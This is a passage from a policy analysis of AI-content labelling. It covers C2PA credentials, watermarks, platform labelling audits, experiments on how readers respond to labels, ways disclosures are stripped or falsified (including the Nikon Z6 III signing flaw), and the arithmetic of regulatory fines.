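Files can lose their credentials before they reach a platform. The Decoder found that Sora's download button saved a video with its credentials, while right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without them. The Post reported that the version of Sora for software developers added neither credentials nor the visible logo.

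Watermarks survive ordinary handling much better, at least in the laboratory. Nemecek, He and colleagues put a watermark from Meta's research tools into 500 AI-generated pictures. They then compressed one copy of each picture, cropped another, and shrank and recompressed a third to imitate a screenshot shared online. Their procedure for checking metadata and watermarks together classified every picture correctly, so the watermark must have remained detectable in all 1,500 altered copies. These changes were mild, and nobody was trying to remove the watermark.

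A surviving watermark helps readers only if someone checks for it. The same researchers note that platforms with C2PA labels did not compare those labels with watermark detector results.

A platform can also strip a picture's metadata and still label it. It can read the manifest during the upload, record that the picture is AI-generated, and then discard the metadata. Readers would see an accurate label, but they would have to trust the platform because they could no longer check the signature.

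### Five platforms, three generators

In October 2025, Indicator tested whether platforms label AI-generated content by publishing 516 posts with AI-generated images or videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool.

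In the repeat audit of March 2026, Indicator posted more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Every platform except Instagram had improved. An analysis by IPTC explains much of the difference between platforms:

| Platform | Share labelled | What it recognized |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | C2PA records from Google and OpenAI, but not Meta's unsigned IPTC field |
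| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's C2PA records and Meta's IPTC field, but not Google's C2PA records |
| YouTube | About 50% | Everything from OpenAI, but not some of Meta's pictures |
| TikTok | About a third | Not some of Meta's pictures |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | Some of Meta's pictures, apparently through the IPTC field, but not C2PA records |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each scored two-thirds because they could read files from two of the three companies. Pinterest missed Google's pictures because its software could interpret only OpenAI's simpler C2PA records, and Google used a different version of C2PA. The device used for the upload also affected whether a label appeared.

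A valid signature did not work on Instagram, but a plain metadata field sometimes did. The reverse was true on LinkedIn, and none of these failures involved forged signatures. IPTC therefore recommends that generators write the same information in both signed and plain metadata. This seems sensible, since the unsigned copy takes almost no effort to add and platforms that can check signatures can still prefer the signed one.

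The results are probably better than what people see in their feeds, because the files came from three large companies that had promised to mark their output. Many other generators add no mark.

Platforms' own figures don't show what share of AI-generated posts are labeled. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* counts posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads whose "AI info" label someone saw or clicked, but it doesn't count AI-generated posts that had no label. A platform could therefore report billions of labels while missing most of its AI content.

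### How three fairly good rates become a poor one

Suppose that generators mark 80% of AI pictures, that 60% of those marks are still readable when the platform checks, and that the platform shows a label for half of the marks it could read. These rates are invented for illustration:

0.80 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.24

Only 24% of the AI pictures would have a label, even though every rate is at least half. That share would rise to just 30% if generators marked every picture, but to 48% if platforms instead showed every mark they could read.

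In the earlier example of a feed with 500 AI pictures and 500 real ones, labelling 24% of the AI pictures would leave 880 pictures unlabelled, 380 of them AI. A reader who assumed that an unlabelled picture was real would be wrong 43% of the time.

The measured rates can't be multiplied in the same way. Rijsbosch and colleagues counted systems, while Indicator counted posts after upload, so its rate already reflects any metadata lost at that step. Multiplying by The Post's survival rate of zero would also imply that no platform ever labels content based on metadata, which Indicator's results contradict.

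A self-declared label typed into an upload form skips the first two stages, so its coverage depends mainly on whether people disclose their AI use.

### Campaign videos

Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reports that by 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos in the US midterm campaign that were made at least partly with AI, and that more than 70% of them had no disclosure of this.

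The real share may be higher, because realistic AI videos are harder to identify without a disclosure and may never be counted. But the count also includes videos that used AI only in place of stock footage, so it doesn't mean that 70% were trying to fool voters.

### Declared and detected AI use in scientific papers

Scientific papers allow a similar comparison, because many journals ask authors to declare AI use and researchers can run the papers through a detector. Subtracting the share of papers that declare AI use from the share the detector flags gives an estimate of hidden use, but that estimate depends heavily on the detector's mistakes.

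Let *f* be the share of papers the detector flags, *s* the share of AI-written papers it catches and *e* the share of human-written papers it wrongly flags. The actual share of AI-written papers is then:

*p* = (*f* − *e*) / (*s* − *e*)

Suppose the authors of 1% of a journal's papers declare AI use, and a detector that catches 80% of AI-written papers flags 15%. The conclusion changes a lot with the rate of false alarms:

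| Human-written papers wrongly flagged | Papers that are really AI-written | Share of those whose authors declared it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17.7% | 6% |
| 5% | 13.3% | 8% |
| 10% | 7.1% | 14% |

Most AI use is undeclared in all three cases, so the general conclusion is fairly safe. But in the last row, about 62% of the flagged papers are human-written, so accusing individual authors would be very unfair.

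Researchers can estimate the false-alarm rate by running the detector on papers published before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This works less well if scientists have since started to write more like chatbots, or if the detector makes more mistakes with authors who aren't native English speakers.

A flagged paper with no declaration might still have followed the journal's rules, because a journal may not require authors to declare help with grammar, while software can flag text that AI only polished. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday report that Anthropic acknowledges this limitation in its watermark, which human writing edited by Claude can also carry.

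### YouTube stops waiting for creators

YouTube used to label videos mainly when creators disclosed AI use. According to its announcement *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*, the label for realistic AI content now appears directly below long videos and on top of the picture in short ones. This is a clear improvement on the label The Washington Post found, which was hidden in the description. Videos that are animated, obviously unrealistic or only slightly altered still have the disclosure in the description.

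YouTube also began detecting realistic AI content itself in May 2026. Creators must still disclose it, but if they don't answer the disclosure question and YouTube's systems detect significant AI use, YouTube adds the label. Creators who think the label is a mistake can change the disclosure.

However, the label is permanent if the video came from one of YouTube's own AI tools or has C2PA metadata that identifies it as fully AI-generated. YouTube treats a signed record as stronger evidence than its own detector's result. But the permanent label also gives creators who don't want it a reason to remove the metadata before uploading.

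YouTube also extended its labels to AI-generated music in October (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube labels AI-generated music*), and X was testing automatic labels in November (Hutchinson, 2026, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*). None of these announcements includes the share of AI content that the systems catch.

Meta has gone further by penalizing creators who don't disclose. Instagram started with profiles that feature AI-generated people. MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label* (2026) reported at the start of September that Instagram would show these profiles to fewer users if they were unlabelled. On 2 December, Meta announced a similar rule for all realistic AI-generated images, video and audio on Instagram and Facebook. According to Harrison Dupré's *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026),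 Meta will limit the reach of unlabelled posts it detects and stop recommending accounts that repeatedly break the rule.

The penalty matters because a creator may expect a label to put viewers off. YouTube says that a label alone doesn't affect how it recommends a video, so a creator caught not disclosing mostly just gets the label that was due anyway. If a creator on Instagram expects the label to reduce a post's views by 10% and Meta's penalty to reduce them by 50%, not disclosing will bring more views on average unless Meta catches more than about one unlabelled post in five. The real threshold may be higher, because a creator can end the restriction on a post by adding the label later.

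The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content, had called on the company to invest in better detection and to show users details of where media came from "at scale". It did so in *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), a case about a video from the 2025 war between the two countries. The December rule encourages self-declared labels, but it doesn't give readers a signed record to inspect.

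### Cameras, phones and editing software

Photographers who want to prove that a picture is real need support for signing in the devices and programs they use. Leica's M11-P was the first consumer camera to offer it, in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Nikon and Sony have since added it to some of their cameras. Support elsewhere is uneven:

| Where | Support for signed provenance | Main gap |
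|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Some Leica, Nikon and Sony models | Older cameras, and owners who don't switch it on |
| Phones | Apple had not committed to C2PA by August 2026 | Pictures from iPhones |
| Editing software | Photoshop and other Adobe programs | Programs that ignore the record or leave it out of date |
| AI generators | OpenAI, Google and Adobe, among others | Midjourney had no signed record in August 2026, and Meta AI seemed to have none in March |

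More AI companies are disclosing AI-generated content. MIDiA Research's *Do watermarks spell the end of AI content proliferation?* (2026) reports that Anthropic now adds signed C2PA metadata to the files Claude generates, worldwide rather than only in the EU.

A platform's announced support for Content Credentials is a poor guide to whether its users will see them. When The Washington Post ran its test, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, were on C2PA's steering committee, and TikTok was a member. All of their platforms removed the credentials. TikTok and LinkedIn had said in 2024 that they would use Content Credentials to label AI-generated video, but neither labelled The Post's clip.

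Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. He expected more of them to show it to users in the following months, and the improvement by March suggests that some did.

Stripping a picture's provenance record harms a photographer more than someone who openly posts an AI picture. The platform can still label the AI picture using what it read during the upload or the poster's own declaration. A news photograph that loses its record looks the same as a fake or a photograph that never had one.

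## How do readers respond to labels and credentials?

A disclosure can reach readers and still fail. They may not notice it, may misunderstand it, may believe the content anyway, or may share the content even though they no longer believe it. Most experiments focus on belief and put the label where people can hardly miss it, so they probably overstate its effect in a feed. For example, if a label lowers belief by 9 points on a 100-point scale among people who notice it, and a third of people notice it, the average effect is 3 points.

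### Do people notice?

Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI-generated picture. Some photographs had a credit, and some AI pictures had a label. Participants were later poor at remembering where the picture came from, and many thought the real photograph was AI-generated. The labels did little to correct these mistakes.

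Icons for signed records may be even easier to miss. Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (*Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, 2023) showed people a diagram of a C2PA-style icon before testing it, and a couple of participants said they would not have noticed the icon otherwise. Similarly, few people noticed when the company name disappeared from Chrome's address bar.

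People also report labelling mistakes that didn't happen. In a survey by Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, one group saw every AI picture correctly labelled. In that group, 67% said they had noticed AI pictures without a label, and 49% thought that some real photographs had one. The questions were somewhat leading, but the answers suggest that many people don't trust labels to be complete.

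### "AI-generated" and "misleading"

In early research on label wording, Epstein and colleagues found that people correctly associated the terms "AI generated" and "AI manipulated" with AI, and took "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them.

Wittenberg and colleagues call these two kinds of label process-based and harm-based. A process-based label describes how someone made the content, and a harm-based label warns that it may deceive. One label can't do both jobs, because AI content can be honest and misleading content can be made without AI:

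| | Honest | Misleading |
|---|---|---|
| **Made with AI** | An illustration of a cracked bridge in a newspaper | A fake picture of a politician |
| **Made without AI** | A photograph of today's flood | A photograph of a 2015 flood, posted as today's |

The label "AI-generated" is accurate for both pictures in the top row, but readers can't tell from it which one is deceptive. "Misleading" fits both pictures in the right-hand column but would be unfair to the newspaper. A platform could use both labels, but they need different evidence. Software can read a manifest to find out whether AI made a picture, while someone has to investigate the claim to determine whether the post is misleading.

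Wittenberg and colleagues tested labels in the United States in December 2023, using only misleading AI-generated images. "AI-generated" reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations, and "Manipulated" reduced it by 0.27. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary, and researchers usually consider 0.2 a small effect.)

In a newer German experiment, *Implied Authenticity Effect*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 Instagram users 12 posts, half of them with AI-generated or AI-altered pictures, and asked whether the events had really happened. The labels "AI-generated" and "Misleading" lowered the ratings of labelled pictures by similar amounts, 0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that people treat any label as a general warning to be careful. But the text under "Misleading" also mentioned AI, so both groups may have been reacting to that.

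Readers can also misjudge how much AI did. Altay and Gilardi found in 2024 that people trusted headlines less when they were labeled as AI-generated, even if the headlines were true or a person had written them. This was partly because people assumed AI had written the whole text. A label that distinguishes modified content from fully generated content might reduce this misunderstanding.

The European Commission's *EU Icons for labelling AI-generated content* reports that adding a word to the basic icon helped in user tests, but doesn't give the number of people who understood the icon with or without the added word. Researchers at AlgoSoc argued that the EU's proposed label worked mainly as a warning because it didn't explain how AI was used.

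### Less belief, including in true claims

A label that makes people doubt everything it touches will reduce belief in fakes, but it will also reduce belief in accurate posts. Höltervennhoff and colleagues designed their survey to tell these effects apart. They showed 1,354 people in the United States and the EU 24 posts that combined real or AI-generated pictures with true or false claims. One group saw no labels, a second saw correct labels, and a third saw labels that were wrong on a third of the posts. The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the group that didn't:

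| Picture | Claim | Example | Effect of labels on people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | False | A migrant mob stormed a hospital in Birmingham | Better |
| AI-generated | True | Lady Gaga will appear in the second season of *Wednesday* | Worse |
| Real | False | Someone saw an unknown species in Chernobyl | Worse |
| Real | True | Someone tried to save ballots from arson in Vancouver, Washington | No significant change |

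Participants seem to have used the label as a shortcut for judging the claim. This helped slightly when the picture was AI-generated and the claim was false. Participants rejected 84.9% of these claims when the picture had a label and 82.1% when it didn't.

Overall, labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. On a scale where 0 means guessing, the average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. The difference is tiny and barely statistically significant, and it depends on the mix of posts. The survey used equal numbers of all four kinds. The same shortcut would work better in a feed where most AI pictures accompanied false claims.

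*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* describes two larger experiments, with 11,044 participants in total, that also found that labels can undermine true claims. Labels made people rightly less likely to think that AI-generated pictures were authentic, but also less willing to believe and share the posts, even when the claims were true.

The Debrief reports on an experiment with more than 400 people in which AI labels made scientific misinformation more credible and correct information less credible. The misinformation result conflicts with the larger survey, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. But the experiments consistently show that labels can make accurate content less credible.

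### When people know and are persuaded anyway

People can accept that AI wrote a message and still find it convincing. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly change that shift, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

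Participants had noticed the labels, since 94.6% of those who saw one believed it. Calling the model an "expert" may have made it sound more reliable than an ordinary label would have.

Other studies have found that labels matter. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people rated the same arguments as less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-generated than when they seemed to come from a person. But people can be swayed by an argument they rate as weak, and Gallegos and colleagues measured the change in people's views directly.

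It can be reasonable to ignore who wrote an argument, because a good reason to support a policy is still good after the reader learns that it came from an AI. But once viewers know that a video confession is fake, it gives them no evidence that the person did anything wrong.

In *Seeing is Believing*, Clark and Lewandowsky tested this second case in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. Participants watched deepfake videos in which someone seemed to confess to a crime or a moral transgression. Some still used the video to judge the person's guilt after a warning that it was fake, including some who believed the warning.

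Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports a similar result from another study. Deepfakes reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected the videos were fake, and fact-checks repaired only part of the damage. So even if every reader had known from a label that the picture of Merz and Epstein was fake, some might still have thought worse of Merz.

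### Sharing and subscribing

There is less evidence on what people do after seeing a label, and it is less consistent. Wittenberg and colleagues found that labels mentioning only AI had little effect on whether people intended to engage with a post, and that warnings about harm were better at discouraging them from sharing misinformation. In the experiments with 11,044 people, however, AI labels made participants less willing to share. All these studies measured stated intentions, and people may be more careful when answering a survey than when sharing posts online.

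Adena and colleagues found that average demand for a news outlet's newsletter hardly changed whichever picture people saw. People who thought the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, even when it was a real photograph. However, the researchers couldn't randomly assign those beliefs, and people who already disliked the outlet may have been quicker to suspect it of using AI.

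More detailed disclosure doesn't necessarily help the publisher. LeeYouk (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, cites an experiment in which detailed disclosures of AI use and human oversight led readers to check sources more often but also reduced trust and subscriptions, although participants said they preferred the detail. A regulator might consider the extra checking a success, but a newspaper that lost subscribers would have a reason to disclose as little as the law allowed.

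### Posts without a label

Labels can also change what people think of posts that don't have one. If some pictures in a feed have an AI label, readers may conclude that the rest are real. Researchers call this the implied authenticity effect. The idea comes from fact-checking research by Pennycook and colleagues, who found in 2020 that putting warnings on some false headlines made people believe the unmarked ones slightly more.

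Tests with AI labels have produced mixed results:

| Experiment | What people judged | Effect on unlabelled items |
|---|---|---|
| Altay and Gilardi | Headlines | None found |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | Whether pictured events happened | A rise of 0.057 standard deviations |
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | Whether claims were true | More belief in false claims with real photographs |
| *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* | Whether pictures were authentic | A rise |

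The German effect is small, about a fifth the size of the label's direct effect. It was statistically significant for real photographs but not for unlabelled AI pictures on their own. The study was too small to show that the effect differed between the two kinds of picture, so we can't conclude from it that labels help people trust only the right pictures.

Pawelczyk and colleagues labelled three of the six AI pictures, which left three AI pictures among nine unlabelled ones. An unlabelled picture therefore had a one-in-three chance of being AI-generated, compared with one in two for the group that saw no labels. Some extra trust in unlabelled pictures was therefore justified for a participant who knew these numbers.

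The same reasoning misleads people when most of the unlabelled AI pictures are deceptive, or when people extend it from the picture to the caption. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' study, participants correctly thought the unlabelled photographs were real, but some then believed the false claims beside them.

Marking real content might reduce the extra trust readers place in unmarked content. Pennycook and colleagues found that adding "Verified" labels to some headlines counteracted this effect, presumably because readers no longer took a missing label as a sign that someone had checked the headline. Signed records from cameras could do something similar for photographs.

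### What Content Credentials do to belief

In a 2023 experiment, Feng and colleagues tested a mock social media feed that followed C2PA's early design guidance. The 595 American and British participants rated nine posts without provenance details, then rated them again with an icon that opened the picture's history. Two of the five authors worked at Adobe, which promotes the technology.

Credentials helped most with deceptive pictures made by combining several sources. Participants' belief in the claims about these pictures fell by 0.8 to 0.9 points on a five-point scale once they could see the pictures' history. Seeing the same picture twice may explain part of the drop, because no group rated the posts twice without credentials.

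About half of the participants saw a feed in which some records had problems. "Incomplete" meant that someone had edited the file without updating its record, and "invalid" meant that someone had tampered with the record. The researchers deliberately didn't explain these terms, because real platforms often don't either. The table shows how belief changed from the first round to the second:

| State of the record in the mixed feed | Posts with an accurate claim | Posts with an inaccurate claim |
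|---|---|---|
| Normal | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| Incomplete | −0.45 | −0.86 |
| Invalid | −1.24 | −0.57 |

A faulty record made people doubt true posts as well as false ones. The rows describe different posts, so it is safer to compare people who saw the same post with its record in different states. For one genuine news photograph, the change in belief in the claim was 1.16 points less favourable when the record was invalid than when it was normal, a larger effect than credentials had on the deceptive pictures.

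Participants confused the credibility of the record with that of the picture. One suggested replacing "incomplete credentials" with "something more condemning", such as "unreliable source". Yet they rated their understanding of the display at 4.11 out of 5. None of the icon designs or names the researchers tried made a significant difference. Honest editing can also leave a record faulty, so a platform that displays every failed check as a warning could harm accurate news more than one that displays nothing.

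Later experiments had more encouraging results for trust, but not for understanding. In one, C2PA labels beside news pictures improved ratings of the pictures' transparency and credibility among 6,114 people in the United States, Britain and Norway. In another, labels about a picture's origin increased trust in the article but not significantly in the picture itself, and many participants misinterpreted them. A signature on a photograph doesn't cover the article around it, so the added trust in the article wasn't based on anything the labels verified.

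Readers can see why the difference between a signed credential and a plain label matters if someone explains it. Höltervennhoff and colleagues described self-declared labels, metadata and AI detectors to focus groups with 18 people in total. Participants considered self-declared labels the least reliable because people could lie, and many preferred metadata. But few had mentioned metadata before the explanation, and some were surprised by how easily it can be removed.

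People scrolling through a feed don't get that explanation. C2PA recommends starting with a small icon that opens a summary and then the full manifest, so readers must click at least once to see the evidence that distinguishes a signed record from a caption. None of these experiments compared responses to the same statement with and without a signature, which would be the most direct test. The research so far gives little reason to expect that most readers would notice the difference.

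Readers would find it even harder to tell a well-protected signature from a weaker one. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a Microsoft report, notes that C2PA had no guidance yet on how a certificate's security level should affect what people see, and warns that people may trust the results too much.

### The cost of admitting it

Disclosing AI use can also make people trust the discloser less. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found this consistently across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. The tasks included writing messages, analysing data and making art, and the people disclosing AI use included supervisors, subordinates and professors. The loss of trust was smaller among participants who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it didn't disappear.

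The basic result was also the same whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. A law can therefore ensure that honest publishers aren't the only ones harmed by disclosing, but it can't be expected to remove the harm.

Believing that AI was involved may lower readers' opinion of the creator more than their opinion of the work. In an experiment described in *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (2024), participants read human-written news, travel tips, health advice and jokes. Those who thought AI had been involved felt more negatively about the creator and were less satisfied, but judged the content itself no differently.

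Creators seem to expect this. One creator LeeYouk interviewed had used generative fill to make magazine pictures fit a layout and hadn't disclosed it. The creator considered the edit minor and worried that viewers who saw a label would assume the whole post was AI-generated and scroll past. Altay and Gilardi's results suggest that the worry was reasonable.

Staying silent is also risky. Schilke and Reimann found that people who used AI lost more of others' trust when a third party exposed them than when they disclosed it themselves. Like Meta's penalty for unlabelled posts, this risk gives creators a reason to be honest only if exposure is likely enough, and it may not be likely enough for a designer whose clients have no way to check.

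The trust penalty for disclosing AI use could shrink as AI use becomes ordinary. Schilke and Reimann leave that question open in *Being honest about using AI work makes people trust you less*, the University of Arizona's publication of their account of the research. If the penalty does shrink, a smaller chance of being caught would be enough to make disclosure worthwhile.

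## How is each kind falsified, and can a regulator prove it?

A disclosure can fail in four ways. A publisher can omit it or make a false one, someone can remove it from the file, or a signer can validly sign a false statement. Signing helps a regulator most when somebody has lied in a signed record, and least when a publisher has disclosed nothing.

| Failure | Who gains | What trace it leaves | Which system exposes it better |
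|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Someone passing off a fake, or a publisher who expects a label to put readers off | Only what the generator left, such as a watermark or the company's logs | Neither, unless the generator's own mark survives |
| False declaration | Someone who wants credit for human work, or wants to discredit a real picture | The statement, and the account that posted it | Signed, because the signer can't quietly change the statement later |
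| Stripping | Someone hiding where a picture came from, or a platform that avoids the work of keeping metadata | Nothing in the copy, but perhaps a watermark or a stored manifest | Signed, if somebody kept the manifest elsewhere |
| Valid signature on an untrue statement | Someone who wants the credibility of a signature | The signature, the certificate and usually a time-stamp | Signed, but only for finding out who signed |

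Omission and stripping are hard to tell apart afterwards. If a regulator finds an AI picture with no mark, the generator may never have added one, a platform may have removed it, or a user may have unknowingly lost it by taking a screenshot. Each can blame another. The regulator can at least test the generator by making a new picture with it and looking for the mark.

### Labels that people learn to trust

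A false label does more damage once people have learned to trust the true ones. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Microsoft researchers warn that visible marks are easy to forge, and that laws requiring them could backfire if people trust the marks without checking them. Someone who sees an "AI" icon on a genuine photograph of an atrocity may not look for the signed record that would show it is real. The researchers did not test this on readers, but it is consistent with the experiments in which people used a label as a shortcut for judging a claim.

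The researchers are most concerned about "reversal" attacks, which make real pictures look synthetic or AI pictures look real. Someone can make a real picture look synthetic without lying. If they use an AI tool to make a trivial change to a news photograph, the tool will correctly record that AI modified it. If a platform then displays only "AI", people have an excuse to dismiss the whole photograph. The researchers recommend showing where the edit was and, if possible, a thumbnail of the original, so that people can see how little changed.

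An attacker could make an AI picture look real by removing its marks and using a stolen certificate to sign a claim that a camera took it. Verification software can reject the picture only if someone has reported the theft and the trust list is up to date.

The researchers also listed 60 combinations of what a checker might find when it looks for a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint. Only 20 gave high confidence, and in all of them either the file has a valid manifest that matches it, or its watermark leads to a stored manifest that matches it exactly. They suggest that public tools consider showing only these results and keeping weaker signals, such as a fingerprint match, for forensic investigators.

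Ignoring the weaker signals would prevent a lot of confusion, but it would leave many legitimate pictures with no result, because a compressed copy from social media will often match neither an attached manifest nor a stored one. A regulator has less reason to ignore these signals, because its staff can compare the copy with the original.

Attackers can learn to remove or forge a watermark by studying how a public detector responds, so the Microsoft researchers recommend extra safeguards before a company makes its detector public. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must offer a free detector, so they can't fully avoid this risk.

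### A valid record on an AI picture

A signed record can mislead by leaving something out. In their March 2026 study, Nemecek and colleagues signed two versions of each of their 500 watermarked AI pictures. One version's record disclosed that an AI model had created the picture. The other's listed only an edit in a program called "PhotoEditor/2.0" and left out the source type, but both versions passed the cryptographic checks.

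The researchers then submitted one of the pictures to Content Credentials Verify, a public checking site. The site identified the picture as AI-generated when it carried the honest record, but displayed it as human-edited, with no mention of AI, when it carried the misleading one. The watermark still showed that AI had made the picture, but the site did not check for it.

The site did warn that it didn't recognize the certificate's issuer, because the researchers had made the certificate themselves. They argue that a certificate from an approved issuer would remove the warning. That is probably true, but a forger would first have to get such a certificate or misuse a product that already had one.

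The misleading record also began with an edit, which the current standard doesn't allow, so a stricter checker might have flagged it. A program that followed the standard would presumably have recorded that it opened an existing picture of unknown origin. That record would be less reassuring than "human-edited", but it still wouldn't show that AI made the picture.

The proposed remedy is to check the record and the watermark together. If a valid record doesn't disclose AI but the picture has an AI watermark, the software reports a contradiction. This check classified all 3,500 test files correctly, including 2,000 with misleading records.

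The perfect score depends on a strong watermark that the researchers controlled. If a weaker watermark had been lost in editing, only the misleading record would have remained, and the joint check would have found nothing wrong. A contradiction also doesn't prove fraud, since a photographer might blur a stranger's face with an AI tool and then save the picture in a program that records only its own edits. I would treat a contradiction as a good reason to investigate, which is more than either check provides alone.

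Nemecek and colleagues also suggest that C2PA could require editing programs to check for a watermark before they sign. This would catch the problem before publication, but each program would need access to many companies' detectors. The shared detection that the EU's Code requires should make that access easier to get.

### A camera that signed other cameras' pictures

Nikon's photo signatures failed within about a week of their release, even though the company had an approved certificate system, an official product and a good reputation. On 27 August 2025, it released software that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs. According to Nikon, the feature was meant to protect people in the imaging industry from falsification, and photographers had to request a certificate online and load it into the camera.

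In early September Adam Horshack, a user of the photography forum DPReview, showed that a Nikon camera's multiple-exposure function could make it sign a picture that another camera had taken. Heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* explains that Horshack didn't have to break the cryptography. The signature was genuine, so checking it could not have revealed the problem, and finding it required experimenting with the camera.

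Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. Correcting the camera's software would not have been enough, because pictures already made using the flaw would still have passed verification. In Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*, Horshack said Nikon would probably have to revoke the existing certificates for this reason.

Later that month, Nikon revoked every C2PA signature issued before it took the function offline, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Honest photographers therefore lost their proof along with anyone who had abused the camera.

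Horshack found that other verification sites still accepted the falsified pictures, according to heise's *Photo news*. Revocation works only if verification software checks for it, so PetaPixel concluded that the verification tools would have to change too.

Nikon could email the registered photographers and withdraw its backing from all the signatures at once, whereas nobody can recall a false caption this way. But the signature was little help to a regulator with a suspicious picture from those first weeks, because real and falsified pictures had the same one.

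### What a signature adds to a case

Suppose a regulator suspects that a news site used AI to make a picture it labelled "no AI used". If the label is a plain caption, the regulator has to establish who wrote it and what it said when the picture was published. The site may already have changed it. A signed, time-stamped record preserves the exact statement and identifies whoever holds the certificate.

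The certificate holder may still deny responsibility by arguing that somebody else used its key. This is more believable if the signing happened on an ordinary computer. The computer's hardware can stop an attacker from copying the key, but *Media Integrity and Authentication* explains that it does much less to stop an unauthorized program on the same computer from using it. Phones are better protected, and well-run servers are better still. A software company could also reply that one of its users supplied the false information. The regulator would then need the company's account records to find that user.

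The hardest part is proving that the statement is false. The generator's logs, a watermark or an original camera file might prove it, but a software guess based on a picture's appearance is much weaker evidence. The Microsoft researchers speculate that good detectors could be about 95% accurate on pictures from known generators that nobody has tried to disguise. They also cite research in which off-the-shelf detectors scored below 70%.

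Even a detector that is 95% accurate is not enough to justify a fine. If 100 of 1,000 pictures labelled "no AI used" were really AI-generated, and the detector were equally accurate on both kinds, it would correctly flag 95 pictures and wrongly flag 45, so about a third of the accusations would be wrong.

A forger who posts a fake from an anonymous account and never signs it leaves no certificate or signed statement as evidence. Liars also have a reason not to sign, because signing makes them easier to catch. Regulators may therefore have the best evidence against companies that joined the system and made a mistake. Compulsory signing would help with companies that regulators can act against, but a forger who already ignores the labelling rules would probably ignore a signing rule too.

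A platform can create some evidence without cryptography. In May 2026 China's internet regulator ordered platforms to make uploaders choose a label before publishing a short video, according to Xinhua's *China mandates content labeling for short videos* (2026). The choices include "AI-generated content" and "no label required", which is for videos of real events. Someone posting an AI fake must therefore either label it or make a false choice, and the platform can keep a record of that choice. Viewers benefit less, because the "no label required" tag is not displayed.

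### When does a fine deter?

A fine deters a publisher who weighs costs against benefits if:

chance of being caught × fine > gain

If a false label earns the publisher €10,000 and the chance of being caught is 1%, the fine must exceed €1 million to make false labelling unprofitable on average. If the regulator also takes back the €10,000, the fine must still exceed €990,000.

The chance of being caught is itself a product, because a regulator has to find the violation, trace it to somebody and prove it. If it finds 10% of violations, traces half of those and proves its case against a fifth of the people it traces, the result is 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.20, or 1%. The table shows how each measure might change these rates. The numbers are invented, and they apply to false declarations:

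| | Found | Traced | Proved | Caught | Fine must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra measures | 10% | 50% | 20% | 1% | €1,000,000 |
| Signing | 10% | 100% | 40% | 4% | €250,000 |
| Platform checks | 50% | 50% | 20% | 5% | €200,000 |
| Random audits | 20% | 50% | 60% | 6% | €167,000 |
| All three | 50% | 100% | 80% | 40% | €25,000 |

Signing mainly helps with tracing and proof. It doesn't help the regulator find more violations, and the chance of catching an omission by someone who never signs stays at 1%.

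Platform checks find more violations because software can examine every upload, and they can also reduce what a publisher gains by omitting a label. If a platform adds the missing label on the first day and the publisher earns only €2,000, the necessary fine falls by four-fifths even if the regulator catches no more violators. Reducing the gain matters most for anonymous accounts, since a regulator can't collect a fine from someone it can't identify.

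**Random audits** find violations that nobody has complained about, and an auditor can ask for drafts and original files. Audits work well against habitual offenders. If 10% of a publisher's items break the rules, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one violation. If only one item in 1,000 does, the chance is 3%, so an audit would probably miss a single important fake in a newspaper.

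Small companies are hard to deter on these figures. For a start-up whose fine is capped at €60,000, the chance of being caught would have to exceed one in six for the expected fine to outweigh a €10,000 gain. In the table, none of the three measures reaches that level on its own. Securities regulators get far more help from investors and journalists, yet they still seem to miss about two-thirds of frauds.

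Higher fines would be a poor substitute for catching more people. Honest publishers can disagree about whether a story is AI-assisted or AI-generated, and a €1 million penalty for choosing the wrong word would encourage them to label everything.

### A few providers or millions of publishers

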